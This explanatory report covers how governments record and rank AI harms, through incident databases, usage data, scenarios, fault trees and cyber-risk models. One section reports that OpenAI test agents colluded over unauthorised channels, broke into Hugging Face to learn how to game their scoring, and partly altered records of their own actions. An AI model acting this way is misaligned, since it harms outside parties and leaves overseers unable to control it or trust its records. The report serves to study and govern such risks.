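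Chatbots that behave like people would be a good subject for such a discussion. In *Navigating the uncharted*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the concern that human-like features can make users, especially young ones, easier to manipulate and unhealthily dependent. A lonely adult may value the warmth that a child psychologist would want removed. Researchers can measure how attached users become, but they can't work out from that how much attachment a society should allow.

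### Records of use

People don't always know or admit how they use AI, so the British institute also wants to observe its use directly. It set up a Societal Resilience Team because governments lack reliable data on how and why different sectors use advanced AI, and with what effects. The team plans to map which sectors and groups use it for which tasks, including uses that employers haven't approved or developers didn't expect. Its methods include collecting data from websites and running experiments in which people use AI in realistic settings.

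The team is also studying which groups and systems are most vulnerable, and how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis. It began with four subjects:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as managing energy grids
- emotional dependence on chatbots
- fraud and other crime
- instability in the financial system

Testing only the AI system may not be enough to identify threats such as financial instability. A trading agent might pass every test and sell shares sensibly when prices fall, but if 20 banks use it, all 20 may sell at the same moment and turn a small fall into a crash. An evaluator with access only to the model can't tell how many banks use it.

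Records of use could also help with the disagreement over overreliance, which the 272 experts ranked low by severity. If the team found that most electricity grid operators depended on the same AI system, a government would have reason to treat the danger as more serious than the experts did. If hardly any did, the low ranking would look about right for now.

The AI Security Institute plans to analyse usage data with developers and law enforcement to learn what criminals ask AI systems to do. Its existing tests use requests that officials and researchers made up, which may differ from what criminals ask. But criminals who download a model and run it on their own computers leave no record with the developer, so this method will tend to miss the more careful ones. Companies also decide how much of their data to share.

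The Societal Resilience Team concentrates on harms it believes it can track and reduce. This is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that are easy to measure, as do the practical criteria in the EU's code.

Some users publish their own records. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with support from the AI Security Institute. Researchers examined more than 180,000 transcripts shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They found 698 incidents of scheming, such as AI systems deceiving users or ignoring their goals, and the number rose 4.9-fold over the six months. The transcripts are a useful check on laboratory tests because they record real conversations. However, the incidents are about 0.4% of what people chose to share, and people are more likely to share a conversation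 in which something strange happened.

### Two collections of incidents

The OECD calls an event an AI *incident* if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet is a *hazard*.

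*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible questions from four existing schemes to 29, to make reports from different countries comparable. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the type of harm, its severity, supporting material, and details of the person reporting. Victims, companies, officials and anyone else who knows about the event can file reports.

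The date, the country and the name of the AI system are all optional. That makes it easier for victims to report, since someone who has lost money to a copied voice probably doesn't know which program copied it. But analysts may be unable to tell whether 50 reports concern the same product.

The OECD has relied on news stories for its public monitor and planned to add direct reports later. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model summarizes the event from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't independently verify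 the stories.

The AI Incident Database is older and depends more on people. It opened to the public in November 2020, according to the database, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to include and search for cases themselves.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Harms, and events that could plausibly lead to harm | Harms and near harms in the real world |
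| How cases arrive | Automated search of world news | Public submissions and editors' research |
| Who classifies them | Language models | Human editors |
| Size in November 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | Entry numbers up to 1828 |

The OECD's total is about ten times as large, but it covers much more than completed harms. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classed as hazards both a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. It classed an AI system's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes as an incident, though he later recovered them. The total is therefore not a count of people harmed, or even of harmful events.

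The databases are much better at revealing kinds of harm that experts might not think of. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two cases in Florida in which fraudsters used AI-made pictures of missing dogs to demand payment for vets' bills. An expert on fraud might have predicted fake kidnappings of children, but probably not this scam. Such cases can give a government ideas for tests and public warnings even if nobody knows how many there are.

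### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months (Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April) and 108 in the three months before that (Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for November to January). The latest 36% increase in entries does not necessarily mean that AI harms rose by 36%.

But many of the new entries describe older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021 that allegedly relied on facial recognition. The list also depends on where the editors looked. Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos in Kosovo, then searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the quarter's 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs, but points out that the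 search preserved cases the international press had mostly ignored.

Entries also differ greatly in scale. One entry covers a $13,000 extortion scam in which a caller used what appeared to be an AI copy of a daughter's voice. Another, from the AI Incident Database's November 2026 listings, covers a romance-scam ring that prosecutors in Taiwan accuse of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about $28 million. The OECD's monitor can also count one event twice, because it adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to create a second entry.

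Most harms never reach either collection. Suppose voice fraud has 12,500 victims in a year and a tenth of them go to the police. If officers recognise that AI was involved in a fifth of those 1,250 reports, 250 cases remain. If newspapers cover one in 50 of these, a database that relies on news will contain five. If growing interest in AI leads newspapers to cover one in 25 the next year, the database will contain ten, even though the number of victims hasn't changed.

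Some harms are much easier to overlook than others. A woman who has lost $4,000 knows it, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system may never learn that it scored her. Atherton's list includes a case in which applicants allege this about one company's hiring tools. Companies also have obvious reasons to keep quiet about their own failures.

Press coverage also varies between countries and political camps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses the MIT repository's categories to compare English-language coverage of AI risks in six countries and among American outlets with different politics. English-language news is a small part of the world's press, so a survey based on it could easily miss a fraud that spreads in Turkish or Vietnamese.

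Three quantities determine the number of incidents in a database:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose use of a chatbot triples in a year, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harms. Recorded incidents will triple (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), although the number of people harmed will rise by only half. A government should care about both that rise and the lower risk per use, but it can't infer either from the incident count alone.

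The same problem affects the long-term trend. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed 2024's total. AI use and public interest in AI also grew quickly in those years. The harm has very probably grown, because many more people now use these systems, but the 50% figure doesn't show by how much.

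Analysts can look at shares instead of totals, but this solves only part of the problem. According to the OECD, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could fall simply because newspapers are publishing more stories about AI companies' stock prices. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' share of the coverage is growing while others' is shrinking. A theme's share may shrink because the harm has become rarer or because it has become so common that it is no longer news.

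To estimate how often a system causes harm, an institute needs to know how much people use it and what proportion of harms get recorded. Institutes come closest to knowing both for driverless cars, because operators can log every mile and collisions are hard to hide. For chatbots, an institute could combine developers' usage data with a survey that asks a random sample of people whether they have suffered a particular harm and whether they reported it. Criminologists have long used victim surveys to estimate how much crime the police never hear about.

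Incident records can also support comparisons that don't require a rate. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics of the database it uses. The study therefore compares similar incidents that did and did not get a response from the companies involved or other organisations, and looks for what might explain the difference. It examines 48 incidents that got a response. The results may not hold for all AI incidents, but they can still suggest what prompts a company to act.

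### The break-in at Hugging Face

A single thoroughly investigated case can matter more than a thousand database entries. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for cybersecurity skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

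OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the people who wrote them hadn't realised that the weakness in the target software couldn't be exploited. Many agents that couldn't solve their tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

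Before this, unauthorised cooperation between AI agents had received little attention as a threat. Few of the documents in the MIT repository covered risks from several interacting AI systems, and only one participant in the 2024 consultation on thresholds raised the subject. After July 2026, governments knew that hundreds of agents could organise themselves against their developer's intentions and attack another company, because it had happened.

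The investigators also learned why the agents did it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written soon after the news broke, repeated OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it into passing them. An entry in the OECD's monitor would probably contain the earlier explanation, because the software writes the summary when it first adds an event.

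The difference affects what a government should worry about. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, protecting the answers better might have been enough. But they were prepared to attack an outside company just to learn more about how a test would be marked, so an ordinary incentive to score well can lead to serious harm. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a separate summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, but much weaker evidence that they want to escape human control for its own sake.

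By cooperating, the agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. An institute that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a large group can do.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. Incident records are usually most reliable when they come straight from a machine, but they may be less reliable when AI agents try to alter them.

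According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Surveys of the public and records of how customers use AI would not have revealed this threat, because no member of the public had used the model. An institute that examines models only when companies are about to release them would also have missed it.

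The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. The agreed scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after that week. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

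Even a perfect investigation of this incident would not show how often such incidents happen. The 700 attackers recruited and instructed one another, so it is more accurate to count them as one event than as 700 separate pieces of evidence. That event happened at one company under unusual conditions, which included impossible tasks. Other developers may have had similar events that nobody noticed or reported.

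METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. With a complete log and the number of agents each company runs, a government could begin to estimate how often agents misbehave.

Companies have little incentive to cooperate with outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI let them in, and they wrote 91 pages about what its agents had done. A company that discovered a similar attack and told nobody would have avoided the embarrassment, and its agents would be missing from any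 count.

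## How is a broad threat turned into a concrete scenario?

The word "scenario" has two meanings in this field. Officials who plan for 2030 use it for a description of a whole country or world, in which AI may be cheap or expensive, reliable or erratic, and controlled by a few companies or many. A government needs several of these descriptions to check that a policy would work in more than one future. People who test AI systems use the word for an account of a single harm, such as the phone call to the grandmother, which a government needs to decide what to test.

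### Five futures for 2030

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials, wrote five scenarios for the future of AI to prepare for the AI Safety Summit that November. It published short versions in *Future risks of frontier AI* and explained the method in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).

The office began with 27 matters that were important to AI's future and very uncertain. It grouped them under five headings: what AI systems can do, who controls them and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. For each heading it described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible futures. Staff compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were varied and interesting. More than 70 experts contributed to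 the work.

The Government Office for Science left out anything the British government might do, because officials were going to test their own policies against the scenarios. It also left out any scenario that was mostly positive, so the bleakness of the five scenarios doesn't show that the experts expected bleak outcomes. The scenarios aren't forecasts either. The office called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", because forecasters have to make assumptions and may miss things such as regulation, public acceptance, or what people can achieve by combining several AI systems.

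The office replaced the set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it wrote with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. The new set uses the same method but makes job losses a sixth heading, separate from how widely people use AI.

| 2023 scenario | The story in brief | Closest 2026 scenario | A change in the scores (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable but erratic open-source systems cause accidents and help criminals | Take-Off, which absorbed it | None listed separately |
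| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big firms' systems automate jobs, and the public reacts angrily | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some made for crime | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One system may be too general for anyone to test fully | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors look elsewhere | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |

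The office added a fifth scenario, Augmented Growth, to the 2026 set to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. Even the lowest capability score now describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The scores are rough, however. For Slow Burn, the score for access to AI is 3 in the main text but 2 in the annex.

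The 2026 edition is a revision, and the Government Office for Science did not check the old stories against events. One of those stories, Unpredictable Advanced AI, describes autonomous agents that seize data and computing power to reach their goals, regardless of the damage to others. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But in the story, open-source developers create such agents in the late 2020s, whereas the real ones ran inside a leading company. Officials who relied on the story would have prepared for the right behaviour but watched the wrong developers.

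Officials can use the futures to test policies for preventing voice fraud. Suppose a government plans to make AI companies block requests to copy a stranger's voice. This could work reasonably well in Transformation Economy, where a few companies control the best systems. It would do much less in Open Frontier, where anyone can download a system nearly as good and remove its safeguards. A 24-hour delay on large bank transfers would help in both, so it is the safer choice whichever future is more likely, although the government still has to decide whether it is worth the inconvenience.

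The office's 2026 scenarios are deliberately broad, and it gives no probabilities for them. It encourages each department to work out what the scenarios would mean for its own area. A department that wants to know whether a particular AI system would help a fraudster needs a much more detailed scenario.

### Finding the step that matters

A version of the voice fraud illustrates the AI Security Institute's method for building crime scenarios. A criminal copies a finance director's voice, phones an employee who can make payments, and asks for an urgent transfer.

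The institute's police partners may know how gangs choose companies and move the stolen money, while its own researchers know what current AI systems can do. Together they can list the abilities the fraud requires: researching the company, copying the voice, holding a convincing conversation, and getting the money out of reach before the bank notices.

They then look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold criminals back. The AI Security Institute plans to break its models of crime into "load bearing activities" to find where AI would help criminals most. If criminals can already copy voices but have too few people who can hold a convincing conversation in English, an AI system that converses well would be much more dangerous than one that copies voices slightly better. If they instead lack bank accounts to receive the money, neither system would help them much.

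*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) has a similar example from cybersecurity. An analyst might find that attackers without AI rarely manage to work through a large codebase. Evaluators would then know to track how well AI models can do this.

Finally, the institute asks how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, known as uplift. It plans studies in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others with only the internet. Suppose 10 out of 50 volunteers with a search engine write a script that would fool an employee, compared with 30 out of 50 with AI. The AI system has tripled the success rate on that step, but this would lead to more fraud only if the difficulty of writing scripts had been limiting it.

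Working with the police ties the scenarios to real cases, but those cases date from when a criminal had to spend hours on each call. If AI makes calls almost free, it may become profitable to steal $300 at a time from people gangs used to ignore. The institute tries to allow for such changes by revising its threat models with outside specialists.

### Fault trees and process analysis

For harms that AI systems might cause without a criminal's help, the institute has adapted two techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

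In *fault tree analysis*, an analyst starts with the event to prevent and works backwards to its causes. Where several causes must all occur, the analyst joins them with AND. Where any one is enough, the analyst uses OR. Here is a small tree for a hospital that uses an AI program to recommend doses:

- A patient receives a wrong dose (AND: all three of the following happen)
  - The program recommends a wrong dose (OR)
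    - The patient's record contains the wrong weight
    - The program miscalculates
  - The doctor accepts the recommendation (OR)
    - The doctor is too busy to check it
    - The doctor trusts the program because it is usually right
  - The pharmacy misses the error (OR)
    - No pharmacist is on duty
    - The pharmacy's software uses the same wrong weight

Suppose the hospital writes 50,000 prescriptions a year with the program, and 1% of the program's recommendations, or 500, are wrong. If doctors accept a tenth of these and the pharmacy misses a tenth of the remaining 50, five patients a year receive a wrong dose.

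The calculation assumes that the pharmacy is equally likely to catch any error. But the wrong weight appears in two places in the tree. If it causes half of the errors, and the pharmacy's software always repeats it, the pharmacy will miss all 25 of those and two or three of the other 25, so the hospital should expect 27 or 28 wrong doses a year instead of five. Drawing the tree shows that two apparently separate safeguards depend on the same number. The cheapest remedy may be to weigh the patient again.

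Patients can also be harmed when nothing in the tree has failed. Suppose the program recommends the right dose from a morning blood test, the patient's kidneys get worse in the afternoon, and the doctor reads the recommendation in the evening. The program calculated correctly and the doctor followed the rules, but the dose is now too high.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is better suited to such cases. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. For every instruction, the analyst considers four possibilities: nobody gives it when it is needed, someone gives it when it is dangerous, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each could happen. In the hospital, the analyst would notice that new blood results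 don't reach the program after it has made its recommendation. The analyst might also consider that if the program seems to work well, managers may cut the pharmacist's night shift, which would remove the safeguard that made the program look reliable.

The AI Security Institute uses both techniques to map the dangers from autonomous AI systems, and regularly talks to developers about the controls they have or expect to have. It is also interested in drawing control diagrams of AI companies themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, so in STPA terms, the people in control lacked the information they needed to give the instruction to stop.

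Neither technique helps an analyst choose which events or losses to start from. For example, a fault tree for wrong doses won't show that the program has also leaked patients' records.

### Breaking an ability into parts

An AI system's ability to run a fraud by itself is too broad for a single test. The AI Security Institute divides such abilities into smaller ones and arranges them in a *directed acyclic graph*, a diagram in which arrows lead from each ability to those that depend on it and never form a loop.

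For the voice fraud, the final ability might depend on finding a suitable company, imitating the director, holding the conversation and moving the money. Holding the conversation depends on replying without a noticeable delay and answering unexpected questions, such as how the director's holiday was. Searching the internet would help with both finding a company and answering such questions, so it has arrows to both. A simple tree would have to include it twice, and testers might unknowingly measure the same ability twice.

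The institute has used this approach to study an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet, and built 50 tasks to test the parts of that ability. The main benefit is early warning, because if each new model can do one more part, evaluators can see the danger growing before any model can do them all.

A system that can do every part separately may still fail at the whole task, because one mistake early in a long task can ruin the rest. Judging it by the separate parts can therefore overstate the threat, but understating the threat is probably more dangerous. A system that can do everything except move the money looks harmless if it has to work alone, even though a criminal can move the money himself.

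### Putting numbers on the fraud

None of these diagrams shows how much harm to expect until someone adds numbers. Suppose criminals make 10,000 fraudulent calls to companies each year. One call in five reaches a person who can make a payment, 2% of those people pay, and the average payment is $50,000:

10,000 × 20% × 2% × $50,000 = $2 million

Now suppose AI lets criminals make 30,000 calls and copies voices well enough that 4% of people pay:

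30,000 × 20% × 4% × $50,000 = $12 million

AI has added $10 million a year to the loss. More calls alone would have raised the loss to $6 million, and more convincing calls alone would have raised it to $4 million. The number of calls matters more in this example because it tripled, while the share of people who pay only doubled. These separate increases, $4 million and $2 million, add up to only $6 million. The other $4 million comes from the additional calls also being more convincing, and an institute that studied only one of the changes would miss it.

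For planning research, the most important input is the one whose uncertainty could change the estimate most. Banks can probably supply the average payment fairly accurately, but nobody knows what share of people will fall for next year's AI-generated voices. If that share could be from 1% to 8%, the yearly loss could be from $3 million to $24 million. An experiment to narrow that range would be much more useful than a better figure for the average payment.

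The uncertainties multiply as well. Suppose each of the four inputs could be half or double the best guess. The estimated loss then ranges from $750,000, with all four at their lowest, to $192 million, with all four at their highest. The highest estimate is 256 times the lowest, although each input varies only fourfold.

Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because a guess that is too high will often offset one that is too low. If each input has a 90% chance of being within its range, the total has roughly a 90% chance of being between $3 million and $48 million. But if the same pessimistic analyst made all four guesses, the errors may not offset each other at all.

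The average payment also does not show rare, very large losses. The Hong Kong video-call fraud alone cost about $25 million, twice this estimate for a whole year.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes current practice as fragmented. Some researchers measure what AI systems can do, some write arguments that a system is safe, and some estimate parts of a risk, but few connect the three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to connect test results to harm. It was a project of SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks.

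The team built nine models of attacks, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state spying on another. It chose them by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping the combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and were likely to benefit from AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

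One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who lock small companies' files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the team estimated the yearly harm as follows:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The team calculated the 6.4% by dividing the attack into steps, estimating the chance of success at each one given success at the step before, and multiplying these estimates.

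The team then estimated how AI would change these numbers, using two existing sets of cybersecurity tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. For each task, it asked experts how often the attack would succeed, and how many groups would try it, if an AI system could do that task but nothing harder.

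Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to answer. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then answered again. The ransom model alone required 50 estimates from each expert.

This took so much work that the human experts covered only that one model. For the other eight, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

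A computer then combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. This produced a spread of possible totals instead of one number. Using only one expert's answers in each round correctly keeps a pessimist's high guesses together.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The increase was largest for the amateur's fraudulent emails, where the simulated experts thought AI could already help personalise messages and research victims. AI systems able to do all the tasks raised the risk considerably further. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across all nine models, so a government that tracked only the success rate of attacks, or only the number of attackers, would miss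 some of the increase.

In two models, spying by a state and ransom attacks on large companies, expected harm was lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges removed some of the very high values, which lowered the average for a reason unrelated to AI's effect on crime.

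### The appearance of precision

An obvious objection is that multiplying guesses on a computer doesn't turn them into knowledge. The $102 million figure could be mistaken for a measurement, but it rests partly on an estimate of 200 attempts a year, which came from three rough calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400. The team chose 200 because it trusted the lowest figure most, and put the plausible range at 75 to 500.

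Some of the links between tests and harm are also weak. The team found no suitable test of an AI system's ability to deceive people, which matters for fraudulent emails and would matter even more for voice fraud. It estimated ransom payments from AI performance on puzzles that include cryptography, but noted that the two are probably not closely related. In its models, the team also left out new defences that companies might adopt and assumed that criminals can get past every safeguard on an AI system.

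The simulated experts may be a bigger problem. On the one model where the team could compare them with human experts, the two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think they can help to compare risks. Even those comparisons could be misleading, because if simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities, they will understate a threat that grows mainly because AI attracts more criminals, relative to one that grows because attacks succeed more often.

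The team replies that people who avoid numbers still have to guess. A company that adds safeguards when its AI system passes a certain test has assumed that passing indicates a certain level of danger and that the safeguards reduce that danger enough. These assumptions can't be checked because nobody has written them down. Published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. The team adds that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. The American nuclear regulator still uses expert elicitation, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

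In the ransom model, each group makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them, or about 13. But the past cases the team used to estimate the number of attempts suggest three or four successes per person, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten. If those cases are typical, the model understates the harm by a factor of two or three. Readers can find this discrepancy in an afternoon because the team published its working. They could not have checked a bare rating of "high" this way.

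The comparison with nuclear power is less convincing. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but criminals don't report their failed attempts. Criminals also adapt when defences improve, which reactor parts don't do. More years of work may therefore improve these models less than they improved models of reactors. For now, the models are probably most useful for showing which input most needs measuring, and the total they produce is much less reliable.

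Uncertainty in a harm estimate is a problem when a legal limit depends on the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would enable, based on the number of extra attempts and their success rate. It then considers which release conditions would keep the harm below a $1 billion legal benchmark. If such an estimate came to $600 million but could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from $200 million to $1.8 billion. The regulator would not know whether the model was within the limit.

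Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to see the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A regulator could then, for example, refuse a release if the chance of harm exceeding $1 billion was more than 5%. Such a rule would account for uncertainty, but it would require good estimates of rare, very large losses, which the team says experts find particularly hard to make.

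## How do threat priorities shape evaluations and red teaming?

To test for a threat on a priority list, testers must first decide which AI system to examine, what to ask it to do, and which results count as a failure. These choices can lead to very different tests for the same threat. For voice-cloning fraud, testers could check whether a publicly available voice program refuses to clone a stranger's voice, or whether a bank's telephone assistant accepts a cloned voice as a real customer's.

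### Japan's guides and evaluation tool

The Japan AI Safety Institute wrote its evaluation guide for companies that develop AI systems or supply them to others. The guide divides AI safety into "perspectives", each with a description of the desired state, possible risks and sample questions for testers. The institute added questions about images in March 2025. In July 2026, it added questions about AI agents, which plan and act with some independence.

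The institute's staff began with the ten principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. They kept the seven that need cooperation among everyone involved in an AI system, then dropped accountability because it largely follows from handling the other six properly. Those six are the "key elements" in the matrix of the October 2025 survey. The staff then selected items related to at least one element from American, British and Singaporean documents on AI safety. The original ten perspectives therefore reflect what other governments had already written, and the guide doesn't rank them by likelihood or severity.

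| Perspective | A question for testers |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | Does the system withhold information that would help with terrorism or a cyberattack? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Can users tell that they are reading the output of an AI system? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Do answers stay the same when a person's sex or nationality should make no difference? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does the system avoid dangerous answers to requests outside its purpose? |
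| Privacy | Does the system refuse to identify a private person from a photograph? |
| Security | Can outsiders make the system reveal confidential information? |
| Explainability | Does the system show the basis for its answer? |
| Robustness | Does the system answer the same question consistently? |
| Data quality | Is the data accurate, and does anyone keep track of its origin? |
| Verifiability | Do logs and documents allow someone to trace the cause of a problem? |
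| Autonomous behaviour (agents, 2026) | Can a person stop an agent that departs from its user's goal? |
| Interaction with outside systems (agents, 2026) | Can staff see how many agents are running and what each has done? |

The guide has hardly any pass marks. For toxic output, a company should measure how harmful its system's answers are and check that the score presents no problem, but the institute doesn't say what score would be a problem. A medical chatbot and a program for writing horror stories need different limits, but two companies could run the same test on the same model, get the same score and reach opposite conclusions.

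The institute recommends testing the training data first, then the model, then the complete system, and repeating the tests after release. The complete system needs its own tests because a harmless model may become dangerous once it can read a customer database. Developers normally do the testing, but the institute also sees value in involving people who did not help build the system.

Automated tools can cover only some of this. To test how a system withstands a determined attacker, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends red teaming on the real system instead of on paper, and has a separate guide for doing so. In March 2025 it tried the method on a prototype and added detailed procedures and sample reports. The sample final report shows that a red team has to set out its members and schedule, a diagram of the system, the information that needs protection, how well the system must do on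 each perspective, the attack scenarios, the results and possible improvements.

Suppose a bank red-teams its telephone assistant. The team maps how the speech software, the language model and the customer database connect, and marks account balances as something a criminal would want. It decides that privacy and security matter more here than explainability. In one scenario, a fraudster calls with a copy of a customer's voice and asks for her balance. The team needs the real system to test this, because the database might block a request that the language model would have granted. If the fraudster gets the balance, the bank might start calling customers back on a registered number.

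A bank applies its priorities when its team decides what to protect and how well. This works for threats to the bank and its customers, but a company that sells voice-copying software might diagram its own system accurately and never consider the strangers its customers could defraud. A government that ranks voice fraud highly would have to ask the company to add that scenario.

Turning either guide into tests takes expertise that many companies lack, so in September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source evaluation tool with ready-made test questions and data, which companies can adapt. The next month it set up a task force to try the tool, with members including Fujitsu, Microsoft and several NTT companies.

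The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists the companies' main complaints. They wanted clearer thresholds, because without them staff often lacked the confidence to decide whether a system was safe enough to use. They also wanted more test data for particular industries and for Japanese concerns, such as public morality and risks related to age. The task force consulted four experts in business practice and law, whose advice included ranking risks and setting target safety levels for each risk scenario and industry. A threat survey ought to help with this, but the summary doesn't mention the one the institute had published more than five months earlier.

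### Did the survey change any tests?

No evidence links the October 2025 survey to any particular test. The institute commissioned the survey partly to help revise its guides, and staff may well have discussed the findings during the revision. But either the later work was based on other sources, or its sources are described too vaguely to tell whether they include the survey.

| Work | Date | Connection with the survey |
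|---|---|---|
| Open-source evaluation tool | September 2025 | Released before the survey; puts the two guides into practice |
| Draft categories for national benchmarks | 29 October 2025 | Presented two days before the survey came out |
| Annual report | March 2026 | Describes the survey as material for designing evaluations, but names no resulting test |
| Summary of the task force's report | April 2026 | No mention |
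| Benchmark work on agents | May 2026 | Test data came from overseas datasets |
| Revised evaluation guide | July 2026 | Not in the reference list, which is incomplete; one passage cites unnamed interviews |

The Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report has the clearest statement of how threat priorities are meant to shape evaluations. It calls the survey "basic material for discussing the evaluation design of AI systems". The institute wanted evaluations that start from effects on society, but the report gives no example of a test that came out of the survey.

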